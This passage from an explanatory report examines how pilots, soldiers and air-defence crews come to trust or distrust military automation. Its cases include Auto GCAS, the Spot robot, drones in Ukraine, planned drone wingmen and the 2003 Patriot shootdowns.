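Pilots' trust also depended on what they heard from other people. They were more likely to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it, rather than a manager or an engineer, and some trusted Auto GCAS before flying with it because they respected the people who had built it. Rumours reduced trust, including one that the system did not work, although none of the crashed aircraft had carried it. Some pilots believed they had flown with Auto GCAS when they had used something else. Trainers could correct such errors without exaggerating what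 the machine can do.

Koltai and colleagues warn that people who helped to develop the system may be biased in its favour, and that interviews cannot establish causes. The pilots' explanations are still useful because they match how the engineers had ranked their design rules. But the study did not measure how the pilots' trust affected their use of the system.

### From flight tests to the squadrons

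As Auto GCAS entered service, the Air Force Research Laboratory began a four-year field study of operational pilots. Researchers planned to visit bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea to track how trust developed, and they issued a large survey in April 2015. They hoped to recommend ways to improve performance and address whatever kept pilots from trusting the system appropriately.

In a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, trust in Auto GCAS was related to the pilots' characteristics, their situation and what they had learned about the system, which broadly matched earlier research on automation. Only about 12 percent had experienced an activation. The rest had to judge the system from training, its behaviour in the background and what they heard about it.

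In interviews during the field study's first year, operational pilots expressed a "healthy skepticism" like that of the test pilots, and stories about saves helped to build their trust. By February 2015, a few months after entering service, the system had been credited with its first save, an F-16 over Syria. Lockheed Martin shows the cockpit display video from the unconscious student's flight. Stories also spread in person. Air Force Reserve Command described how a pilot whom the system had saved visited Edwards Air Force Base with his instructor and met the testers who had proved the system there. They met in an auditorium named after a test pilot who died in 2001 in the kind of crash the system is designed to prevent.

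A save shows that the system worked, so it is a better reason for trust than a friendly voice or a humanlike face. But stories are selective, because a needless pull-up is less interesting to retell and a pilot may not survive a crash that the system fails to prevent.

Richardson, Truong and Choi (2019), in *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors*, also analysed answers from 142 active-duty F-16 pilots, probably from the same survey. They tested a standard theory that people adopt technology they find useful, and are more likely to find it useful if it is easy to use. They used structural equation modelling, which estimates several linked relationships at once. Perceived usefulness was strongly related to use of Auto GCAS, and ease of use was moderately related to perceived usefulness.

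This fits the idea that pilots accept the system because it does something valuable for them. But a survey taken at one time cannot show whether pilots found the system useful before they accepted it, and pilots who leave it on may come to regard it as useful. The system also takes little effort to use, because it runs in the background without any action from the pilot.

Research on a different system in service gives another reason to be careful about applying laboratory results. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) studied British railway signallers who supervise software that sets routes for trains. They observed experienced signallers in four signalling centres for 90 minutes each and compared the signallers' behaviour with their answers to a questionnaire about trust. Laboratory studies had consistently found that a machine's reliability and competence mattered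 most to trust, but among the signallers the strongest factor was understanding the system.

One likely reason is that a safety system has to be reliable before it enters service. If every signaller uses reliable software, differences in reliability cannot explain much of the difference in their trust. Laboratory researchers, by contrast, choose how often a machine fails, and their volunteers are usually novices with little time to learn how it behaves. The test pilots' emphasis on false alarms and performance is closer to the laboratory findings, perhaps because they used Auto GCAS while engineers were still developing it.

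The signallers also had more choices than most laboratory volunteers. They rarely turned the software off, but they often stepped in briefly to set a route before it could. An experiment that only lets people accept or reject a machine would miss this kind of partial reliance.

### How many pilots it has saved

The Air Force credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). The same site repeated those figures in November 2025. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots in the 12 F-16s because one was a two-seater. The F-22 carries one person, so the total is 15 aircraft and 16 pilots.

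Other counts are lower. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reported that Lockheed Martin officially recognised only one of the F-22 saves, from June 2020. It also reported that all active F-22s, nearly all of the Air Force's F-35As and roughly two-thirds of its F-16s carried the system.

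Asia Times reported that the Air Force Safety Center can take up to three months to review the data before it confirms a save. Investigators have to decide what would have happened without the system. A pilot who was unconscious in a steep dive would almost certainly have crashed, but a disoriented pilot might have recovered in the last second.

Activations are far more common than confirmed saves. About 17 of the 142 pilots surveyed had experienced an activation, more than the number of F-16s the system had saved across the whole Air Force by 2022. Some of those activations may have been deliberate demonstrations, and others may have been needless or come when the pilot was about to recover anyway. A count of saves doesn't measure how often any of these occur, although needless activations were what the test pilots cared about most.

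AFRL also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of fatal F-16 crashes of this type. Koltai and colleagues describe the figure as the maximum share of past accidents that engineers designed the system to prevent, so it does not measure how far crashes have fallen since 2014.

### What changed pilots' minds

Psychologists arrived too late to shape the features that test pilots valued most. Engineers had set the 1.5-second limit and tested a full version of the system by 1998, and Ho's study began in 2012. The study recorded why the pilots trusted the system and drew lessons for future ones. Later advice from psychologists may have helped operational pilots, but no comparison group went without it, so nobody can measure its separate effect. The Air Force could have given some squadrons briefings based on the research a year before others, then compared how often pilots switched the system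 off.

The evidence is stronger for engineering that drew on pilots' judgement. The pilots said they trusted the system because of its lack of false alarms and its familiar pull-up, and engineers had worked out both through flight tests with pilots. Those tests used a psychological measure, the pilots' ratings of their own anxiety, but the engineers used it to adjust the system rather than to change the pilots' attitudes.

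Visible results also mattered. Test pilots trusted Auto GCAS before it had saved anyone in service, because they had seen it work in tests. Most operational pilots had never experienced an activation, so rescues of other pilots gave them evidence they could not easily get themselves. Good engineering and visible results also depend on each other, since the system cannot save a pilot who has switched it off in annoyance.

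Marine Corps aviators pushed for a similar system in their Hornets after seeing Auto GCAS save Air Force F-16 pilots, according to NAVAIR, although a series of crashes between 2010 and 2016 had already given them a strong reason to want one. In budget documents quoted in Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025), the Navy conceded that Auto GCAS "could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 mishaps over the past two decades". Congress had told the Navy to find ways to make these aircraft safer in a law for fiscal year 2019, but this had little result until 2025. In 2026, Aviation Week reported that the Navy would begin fitting the system to its newer Super Hornets and Growlers. Pilots and safety advocates had wanted it long before the Navy acted.

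### Why trust in an armed robot may be different

Auto GCAS has one narrow task, and everyone agrees on what counts as success. Testers can fly an aircraft at a mountain and see whether it pulls up in time, and engineers can compare the system's behaviour with records of past crashes. It is often much harder to establish whether an armed robot has chosen the right target, even afterwards, and people may disagree about whether the target was legitimate.

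The collision avoidance system also works in more stable conditions than an armed robot would. Mountains stay where the map shows them, while an enemy can hide, use decoys or change tactics once it learns how a robot chooses its targets. A robot's good record in past fighting may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will perform in future.

The consequences of mistakes also differ. Auto GCAS acts when the pilot would otherwise probably die, and a needless pull-up usually takes control away for only a few seconds. An armed robot that acts needlessly may kill a civilian or a fellow soldier. Auto GCAS protects the same pilot it overrides, so a pilot who trusts it mostly risks their own life. A soldier who trusts an armed robot, or a pilot who trusts an armed drone wingman, also puts other people at risk.

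The way engineers developed Auto GCAS may carry over to armed robots better than pilots' trust in the system. Designers could ask soldiers when they would want a robot to hold its fire, much as flight testers asked pilots to show when they would pull up. But designers would have no physical limit to compare the soldiers' answers with, whereas flight testers could compare each pilot's choice with the last moment at which the aircraft could still miss the ground.

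## Robots and drones in exercises and in war

Auto GCAS runs in the background without any action from the pilot, but a soldier usually has to decide to use a robot, wait for it and bring its spare batteries, and can often leave it behind. Exercises and combat therefore show how much people rely on a machine when they have a choice, although researchers have much less control over conditions there than in a laboratory.

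### The robot dog at West Point

Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, Spot, can climb stairs, avoid obstacles and send back video from all around it. A team of psychologists brought it to summer field training at West Point, where 357 cadets took part in their study. About three in four had never used a robot in training. The researchers explained Spot's features in a couple of minutes, then let the platoons decide whether to use it. Heidi Segars and Ericka Rovira described the results for the Modern War Institute.

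Cadets used ordinary speech to give the robot orders, such as "crouch behind a tree". A researcher steered it by remote control as if it were obeying on its own, much as Yurkovich's team had done with the Marines. This kept the robot's behaviour consistent during an exercise that counted towards the cadets' grades. The researcher followed the squad on foot, so it is unclear how many cadets believed the robot was controlling itself.

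Some platoons carried out a raid, a quick strike on a group of buildings, and Spot was waiting for them near the objective. Many cadets rolled their eyes at it. Some platoons abandoned it and others kept it in reserve, but many eventually sent it ahead to look for the enemy while they stayed under cover. It also climbed stairs and entered rooms before they did. One cadet said it had passed through an area with a trip mine that would otherwise have caused a simulated casualty. Even so, most cadets on the raid did not trust Spot enough to use it until near the end.

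Other platoons had to march a long way through thick woods to attack an enemy vehicle. Some of these cadets were enthusiastic at first, and one compared Spot to the Terminator. But the robot was so loud that they thought it gave away their position. It also struggled on the rough ground and walked more slowly than they did, and they eventually left it behind.

Segars and Rovira describe the march as a failure to maintain trust. They recommend features that signal a robot's reliability, ways to repair trust after a mistake, and closer attention to what soldiers need. The last is the most relevant, because the cadets on the march had judged the robot correctly, and an apology would not have reduced its noise. As a group, the cadets who came to rely on Spot around buildings and gave up on it in the woods were close to calibrated trust.

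The complaints would probably apply to an autonomous version too, since the machine itself caused the noise, the slow pace and the poor footing. Spot's success as a scout is weaker evidence about autonomous robots, because it depended partly on a trained person who understood the cadets' orders and knew the robot's limits. A robot that misheard an order or entered the wrong building might have lost the trust of the raiding platoons as well.

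The article does not report trust scores for either mission, the number of platoons that used Spot, or whether the researchers assigned the missions at random. Differences between platoon leaders may have affected the results, and one leader asked sarcastically what the robot could do. The Buccino Leadership Institute at Seton Hall University argues that when leaders take no interest in robots, soldiers often come to see them as distractions or burdens. That is plausible, but the West Point researchers did not vary what the leaders said.

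In questionnaires from 55 cadets whose squads had worked with Spot, those who found the robot more likeable tended to trust it more (a correlation of 0.50), as did those who thought it more intelligent (0.36) or safer (0.32). Trust was not significantly correlated with how humanlike or how alive the robot seemed. Even likeability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in trust, and cadets may have liked the robot because it had helped them. The sample also left out the squads that never used the robot, and those squads probably included many of its harshest critics.

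Some trust in a robot may be trust in the person controlling it. *The Influence of Operator Trust on Human-Robot Interaction Within Teams* (2024) reports on Spot in military training exercises, apparently as part of the same project. The more people trusted the robot's operator, the more they tended to trust the robot, rely on it and be willing to use it again. Improving soldiers' relationship with the operator might therefore increase their use of a remote-controlled robot, but a fully autonomous robot would have no operator.

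### Measuring trust in armed robots

The Army's Armaments Center, which ran the soldier surveys described earlier, has also studied soldiers who had the machines in front of them. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes this work with 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events. The work was part of a Pentagon programme, begun in 2023, to develop ways to measure calibrated trust.

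| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top war game | 13 | Planned attacks without robots, then with the armed robots and drones planners expect by 2030 and 2040 |
| Demonstration | 10 | Handled four drone systems, watched them drop munitions and heard why they sometimes failed |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Fought with a simulated armed drone and an armed four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Tried out new systems against human opponents over three weeks, by day and night |
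| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from a drone (18 soldiers) or trained with an armed four-legged robot (6) |

The live-fire event came closest to a test of calibration. The researchers divided the 18 drone users into three groups, whose drones performed with varying success. Comparing the groups would have let them see whether trust followed performance, but the event ended when all three drones had broken. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six users aligned its sights and completed a round of practice.

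Mezzacappa and colleagues call the loss of the drones an important data point on soldiers' trust, but it is also evidence about whether soldiers should have trusted them.

The paper does not report how much the soldiers trusted any of the machines, because the team was still analysing its data, but it does report a problem with the new questionnaire. The team had written its own questions, including whether soldiers would prefer an AI or a human "battle buddy" for tasks such as providing covering fire, because existing scales were based largely on civilians and inexperienced troops. A statistical analysis sorted the answers into four groups. Three groups covered whether the device worked and followed the plan, how dangerous it seemed, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth consisted of favourable statements about trust, but the answers to them ran in the opposite direction from what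 the researchers expected.

They concluded that the questionnaire might not be a clear measure of trust, partly because some questions were confusing. Until the Army has a better measure, it will struggle to tell whether a course has changed soldiers' trust in a weapon, let alone whether that trust better matches the weapon's actual reliability.

Researchers can also observe what soldiers do. In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the new technology, even after substantial training. The researchers suggested this might be because the equipment was at an early stage of development and completely new to the soldiers. More practice would fix only the unfamiliarity, since engineers would have to develop the equipment further.

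### Attachment to bomb-disposal robots

Some soldiers become attached to robots without encouragement from psychologists. A Marine told González about a bomb-disposal robot that survived so many explosions that its team drew tattoos on it with marker pens. When a bomb finally destroyed it, the story goes, each member took home a tattooed part. Other bomb-disposal teams wrote to manufacturers about their robots' bravery. Julie Carpenter, an American researcher who studies how people behave with new technologies, based much of a 2016 book on bomb-disposal personnel's accounts of working with robots.

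This affection, like the mourning for Boomer, seems to have come after a robot had served well, and troops still had to send even well-loved robots towards explosives. A team too fond of its robot might hesitate to risk it and put a person in danger instead, but none of the troops González quotes described doing so. These stories are selected, and some are second-hand, so they cannot show how common such attachment is.

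### Naval aviators and the people behind drones

Greg Smith's *Trusting Autonomous Systems* gives a clearer case of mistrust limiting use. By 2015, naval aviators had shared the sky with drones for nearly a decade but still routinely changed their routes to avoid them. Smith writes that it is useful to be warned that a nearby drone has lost contact with its operator and is flying a preprogrammed course, but that the warning "raises the hair on the back of an aviator's neck". Most drones flew only scheduled missions in airspace set aside in advance. The vast majority of naval aviators were not comfortable sharing a band of altitude with a drone, even in daylight and clear weather.

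Part of this caution was a response to the technology's limits. It was sensible to keep drones and crewed aircraft apart until the drones had better ways to see and avoid other aircraft, and the crewed aircraft had better information about where the drones were going. Smith considered such improvements necessary, but thought training, shared missions and technical understanding were needed too.

He expected organisation to be the limiting factor. An aviator needs the same amount of trust to fly close to a drone whoever controls it, but may find it easier to trust an operator in the same aircraft or squadron than a stranger on another continent. The study of Spot's operators is consistent with this, as is the finding that air controllers who had more contact with drone crews were more likely to prefer drones. This evidence is weak because none of it comes from an experiment that varied the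 amount of contact. But it suggests having pilots of crewed aircraft and drone operators live and train together, a remedy that does not require changing pilots' opinions of machines.

Officers' career interests may be an obstacle. One reader of Smith's article recalled a plan for organising new helicopter squadrons that met fierce opposition because it did not preserve enough command positions. The final version, the reader wrote, gave up some practical benefits so that officers could get the jobs they needed for promotion.

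Pilots can also reject a drone for reasons largely unrelated to its reliability. In the 1960s the Navy flew an uncrewed anti-submarine helicopter, the QH-50, from its destroyers. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Unmanned Future Threatens Pilot Identity*, aviators rejected it because it did not fit their idea of themselves as people who flew jets high and fast. Ships' officers operated it as a side duty instead, often with little training and for only a few months at a time. Such neglect could give a useful machine a poor record, which would then seem to justify the pilots' rejection.

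*Winged Luddites*, an essay in War on the Rocks, accuses current naval aviation leaders of holding back carrier drones through cautious, lengthy studies and deliberate limits on what the aircraft can do. Navies also use long studies to find out whether a drone works, so slowness alone does not prove prejudice. If the accusation is right, training junior pilots to trust drones would do little to change their leaders' decisions.

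### The drone that Apache crews left behind

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, examines a wider range of obstacles, using drones as its main example. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer who now works at the research organisation GovAI, draws on interviews and his own service.

From 2014 the Army paired crews of Apache attack helicopters with the Shadow, an older surveillance drone that a ground crew operates. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in some of the wind and rain that Apaches could. The helicopter crews were already busy, and working with the drone often meant dealing with technical problems in flight. Units began leaving their Shadows at home when they went to war. One company commander said they had more reliable surveillance aircraft where they were going.

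Jim Lollar, a former Shadow operator, told Steckler that infantry units had regarded the drone as a "valued asset", while aviation units saw it as "just a liability". As with Spot, opinions of the machine depended on its job. Army aviators did not object to all drones. In Iraq in 2006, a task force paired Apaches with several kinds of drone, and its brigade commander said this raised the mission success rate from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. The figure is a commander's claim about his own unit, but it suggests that the problem with the later programme was the choice of drone.

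The Army kept the Apache-Shadow pairing until 2025. It named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly, he writes, because the squadron was committed to the pairing. The Army published papers praising the pairing as late as 2024, months after announcing its end. Junior leaders had few ways to report their doubts, and the Army tended to promote officers who reported success. If psychologists had persuaded the crews to trust the Shadow more, they might have prolonged an expensive mistake.

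### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine and Russia each build millions of uncrewed vehicles a year, mostly small drones that a pilot flies by watching a video feed. Ground robots are also important in the war, but nearly all of these machines still depend on a human operator.

Software usually helps with only part of a flight. With terminal guidance, a pilot picks a target, and the drone continues towards it if jamming cuts the radio link. Steckler cites a March 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, although the strikes remained imprecise. At those rates, a unit would need to launch fewer than two drones for each one that arrived, instead of five to ten.

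A pilot does not need much trust in terminal guidance to use it, because it takes over, like Auto GCAS, when the person can no longer do the job, and without it the drone would probably be lost anyway. Mistakes are also cheap, since most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000 each. One soldier, asked about the risk that new technology would fail at the front, told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in August 2025 that AI was in use "virtually everywhere" but that people had to remember it could make mistakes.

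Neither man expressed much trust in the technology, yet Ukrainian forces use it widely. Two remarks are weak evidence of what troops in general think, and this wide use is more informative. Forces can rely on a machine without trusting it much if it helps on average and its failures do little harm. The soldier's rule would be reckless for a weapon that chose its own targets near friendly troops, because the first failure could kill some of them.

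Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and is still recruiting. Steckler says this is because people still outperform the available autonomous systems. Many units have dealt with jamming by connecting the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable, which keeps a person in control. The technology's developers also acknowledge its limits. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells AI guidance modules, called the state of drone swarming "overstated". Mistrust of autonomy could still be part of the reason units keep a person in control.

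Some of the resistance to drones in Ukraine came from senior leaders. The defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska says they at first opposed both video-guided drones and the later fibre-optic ones because the drones seemed low-tech. Demand from front-line troops eventually overcame those doubts.

### Which barriers would more trust remove?

Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups. He does not estimate how much each would shrink if soldiers trusted machines more, but his examples give a rough idea:

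| Barrier | One of Steckler's examples | Would more trust among operators help? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection software that drones can carry performs about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions | No |
| Cultural inertia | In 2016 a general argued against buying more drones at the expense of crewed aircraft | A little, though the resistance came from a senior leader |
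| Bureaucracy | A programme meant to deliver thousands of drones by August 2025 delivered hundreds | No |
| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone to pay for a better one | No |
| Industry | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earths | No |
| Testing | A drone that had not been through enough tests coped badly with jamming in Ukraine | No, and operators would have been wrong to trust it |
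| Integration into units | A warship captain put off an AI software update during combat | Yes, if the update worked |
| Human oversight | Aircrews in Afghanistan sometimes waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Perhaps, if commanders also trusted the system |

The warship captain's delay is the best example of mistrust holding back a system that was ready to install. A defence official told Steckler that the captain put off the update in 2024, during fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, because of uncertainty about using the AI in combat. Steckler blames a lack of doctrine and training, but the captain may also have had good reason not to change the ship's software during the fighting. The paper does not say how well the update worked.

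A list of barriers does not show how much each one matters. Steckler writes that trust in AI systems "will ultimately dictate the scale of their use", and he may be right about the long run. Once the military has large numbers of working drones, its operators' reluctance could become the main obstacle. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) similarly treats buying military AI and building troops' trust in it as related but separate problems.

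For now, the other barriers appear to matter more than mistrust. The American military has adopted AI faster for analysing intelligence and selecting targets, as with the Maven system in the Iran war, than for flying drones. A general mistrust of AI would have slowed both. Different people use the two kinds of system, so the comparison is not decisive, but it fits Steckler's view that software is easier to build and distribute than autonomous aircraft.

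Some efforts to remove the other barriers could make mistrust more reasonable. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered its weapons-testing office to cut its staff by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent. Soldiers in the Armaments Center's survey had said independent test results would help persuade them to rely on a machine. If the military tests less, it may field drones sooner but have less evidence to offer the people who must use them.

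### Drone wingmen

The Air Force will soon have to deal with these problems in the cockpit. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft are semiautonomous jets that will carry weapons, fly alongside crewed fighters and take direction from the fighters' pilots. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that the Air Force has ordered two designs into production. It expects them to enter service around the end of the decade and plans to have at least 500 by 2032. F-22 pilots will be the first to control them from the air.

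Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary, thinks simulators are the best place for pilots to learn to use the drones, because they can complete many more trials there than in the air. Stassis reports Kendall's claim that, in simulated battles, pilots with drone wingmen were soundly beating those without them and losing no crewed fighters. Kendall once asked a group developing tactics for the drones why there was not more resistance. A young fighter pilot replied, "Sir, these things are going to save our lives."

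If that pilot is typical, the Air Force may have less mistrust to overcome than it expects, but people who work on tactics for a new aircraft are probably keener on it than most. The simulated drones also behave as their programmers think real ones will. Pilots can therefore use a simulator to learn what the drones are for and how to direct them, but not to discover a fault that nobody thought to include.

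In TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, Navy tactics instructor Mark Jbeily says aviators will need to trust drones as much as they trust human wingmen. According to the article's headline, they must gain that trust "by actually flying with them". The services are using both simulations and real aircraft. Naval Aviation News' *F-35 Pilots, Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft Hone Tactics in Joint Simulation Environment* (2026) describes a simulated demonstration of F-35s working with the Navy's planned drones. The U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026) describes operators using one of the real aircraft early in its development so that their experience could shape tactics.

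Kendall worries that the Air Force will treat early setbacks in its large Red Flag exercises as an excuse to "retreat". Whether a retreat would be a mistake depends on what goes wrong. If pilots are still learning to direct the drones, more practice may solve the problem. If the drones cannot keep up with the fighters, the Air Force would be repeating the Army's experience with the Shadow drone.

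Kendall also recalled flying in an F-16 that engineers had modified to use AI. After a flight, the testers would run a million simulations overnight and adjust the software for the next day. This improves an aircraft quickly, but it complicates his idea that operators build up trust over time. An update could change how a drone behaves, and a pilot's past experience with it would then be a poor guide unless someone told the pilot what had changed.

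Even a pilot who trusts the drones may have no attention to spare for them. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, told a conference on 1 December 2026 that the mental load on operators was already "literally overwhelming". He warned that once the service had connected everything, it could give people more data than they can handle. He wants controls as simple as a phone's, however complex the system behind them. The analyst Heather Penney raised the same problem in a report described in Defense News' *US Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says* (2022). She said that pilots must be able to depend on the drones and to direct them without being overwhelmed.

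Trevithick notes that past proposals have ranged from three to eight drones for each crewed fighter. If a pilot needed five seconds to check each drone, one round of checks would take 15 seconds with three drones and 40 seconds with eight. A pilot who doubts a drone will check it more often, which adds to this time. The 13 fighter pilots in the simulator study reported less workload with drones they trusted more.

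The Air Force could reduce pilots' workload by persuading them to check the drones less, which would help if the drones were reliable. But a busy pilot may already accept whatever a drone proposes for lack of time. The simple display that Cropsey wants would therefore still have to show the pilot when a drone was going wrong.

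## Accidents in which people trusted the machine too much

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews shot down two friendly aircraft with Patriot missiles, killing three aircrew. The Patriot is an air defence system with a radar that tracks objects in the sky and a computer that classifies them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The Army had trained its crews to trust the computer, which misclassified the aircraft both times.

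### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, and got no reply. With about one minute to decide, they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed the pilot and navigator.

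If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real, and their training had not covered how to identify false alarms. The inquiry listed eight contributory factors:

| Factor | What the inquiry found |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the known Iraqi threat, so they were very broad |
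| Rules of engagement | They did not stop a crew from firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system |
| Isolation of the battery | Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| Patriot's identification codes | The battery had not loaded the unencrypted codes that all coalition aircraft used |
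| Tornado's identification equipment | It had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit did not display |
| Routes and airspace control | The return procedures ignored the positions of the Patriot batteries |
| Instructions to aircrew | They were misleading about flying without working identification equipment |

Only one of the eight factors mentions trust. The summary does not rank them, but it concludes that a reply from the Tornado's encrypted identification equipment would have prevented the shootdown. Even a sceptical battery crew would have had little information to judge by, because the electronic query had failed and they could reach headquarters only through another battery's radio.

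### The F/A-18

After this accident, commanders wanted another check before the system fired. In *Patriot Wars*, the Army psychologist John Hawley (2017) explains that they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired by itself. The interceptor steers with its own seeker as it nears its target, and with no ballistic missile there, the seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White.

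On this account, nobody decided to shoot at an aircraft, and the officer may not have intended to fire at all. The commanders' safeguard depended on someone remembering the system's mode under pressure, and this kind of engagement often leaves too little time to consult a higher authority.

According to the official summary, as reported in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two Patriot batteries mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and soldiers violated standard launch procedures. Hawley, however, maintains that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Both could be true if the training differed from the written procedures, but the summary did not specify which procedures the soldiers had broken.

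An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this a clear case of hindsight bias, because the board already knew what the interceptor had hit. White's father, who had flown in combat in Vietnam, did not want anyone punished. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) quotes him as saying, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible."

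UPI (2003) reported that White named avoiding American Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home. His mistrust was justified, but it could not protect him, because the people relying on the system were on the ground.

### A good record can mislead

The Patriot did well against its intended targets. A Defense Science Board (2005) task force found that over 30 days it engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period.

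The system shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 friendly sorties, or one in every 20,500. Those two aircraft made up 18 percent of the 11 targets it engaged. The 18 percent figure is more useful to a crew that has to decide whether to believe an alarm than the rate per sortie, which makes the system seem very safe. There were only nine real missiles, so a computer that mistook one friendly sortie in about 4,600 for a missile would have raised as many false alarms as true ones. Sonar operators who search for rare mines face the same problem.

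The Defense Science Board concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft, and repairing the identification system, which had already performed poorly in exercises. Only the first of these would require more judgement from the crew. People also misidentify targets when they aren't using a Patriot. In a third incident, the pilot of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

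### How crews learned to defer to the computer

Hawley, who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, traces the crews' trust to decisions the Army made long before the war. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be little else to hit. The Patriot worked lower down, among aircraft that were harder to tell apart. Early studies found its automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army introduced the system in the 1980s, it issued guidance against using that mode.

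In the Gulf War of 1991, Patriot crews switched to automatic because intercepting Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles took calculations too fast and complex for a person. There were anecdotal reports that they nearly hit friendly aircraft, but they hit none. The Army was pleased with the Patriot, and Hawley believes that its satisfaction turned into complacency and then into unwarranted trust. It began using less experienced crews and training them less. The remaining training emphasised "rote drills", as the Army's own board later complained, and instructors judged crews by whether they completed the steps correctly.

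Such drills could have made crews rely too much on the machine without changing their attitude to it. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that Major General Michael Vane, then chief of air defence artillery, was concerned about both the crews' behaviour ("lack of vigilance") and their attitude ("unwarranted trust in automation"). Nobody appears to have measured the crews' trust before the accidents, so the diagnosis of unwarranted trust rests on their training and actions.

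Hawley's explanation predates the event. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning the Army about using the automatic mode, and a technical specialist on the 2003 investigation told him that he had predicted everything that happened. That is impressive, but he was an insider whose advice the Army had ignored, and he concedes that researchers in his field predict the kinds of error much better than their number or timing.

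*Machine Failing* (2024) instead attributes the Patriot shootdowns and several other military accidents to flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software. In one of its cases, the destroyer USS *John McCain* collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. The Tornado inquiry also supports this explanation, because the Patriot's overly broad criteria were part of its programming. The two explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies, since teaching crews to be sceptical would not have changed the criteria.

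### Why it is hard to watch a reliable machine

In the e-mail that led to Hawley's study, Vane asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained much of the difficulty twenty years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people the tasks they could not automate. These usually include watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

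Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch for more than about half an hour a display on which very little happens. An alarm can help, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working.

Taking over is also harder for someone who has only been watching. Manual skills fade without use, and people are most likely to have to take over in unusual conditions, which demand more skill than normal. Someone who steps in suddenly may not have time to work out what the process has been doing and what it will probably do next, which a person controlling it by hand would already know.

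Bainbridge saw a further problem in asking people to check a computer's decisions. If the computer was installed because it can use more information than a person, or use it faster, nobody can repeat its reasoning in real time, and the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may require the greatest investment in training, but the Army had reduced its investment in training after 1991.

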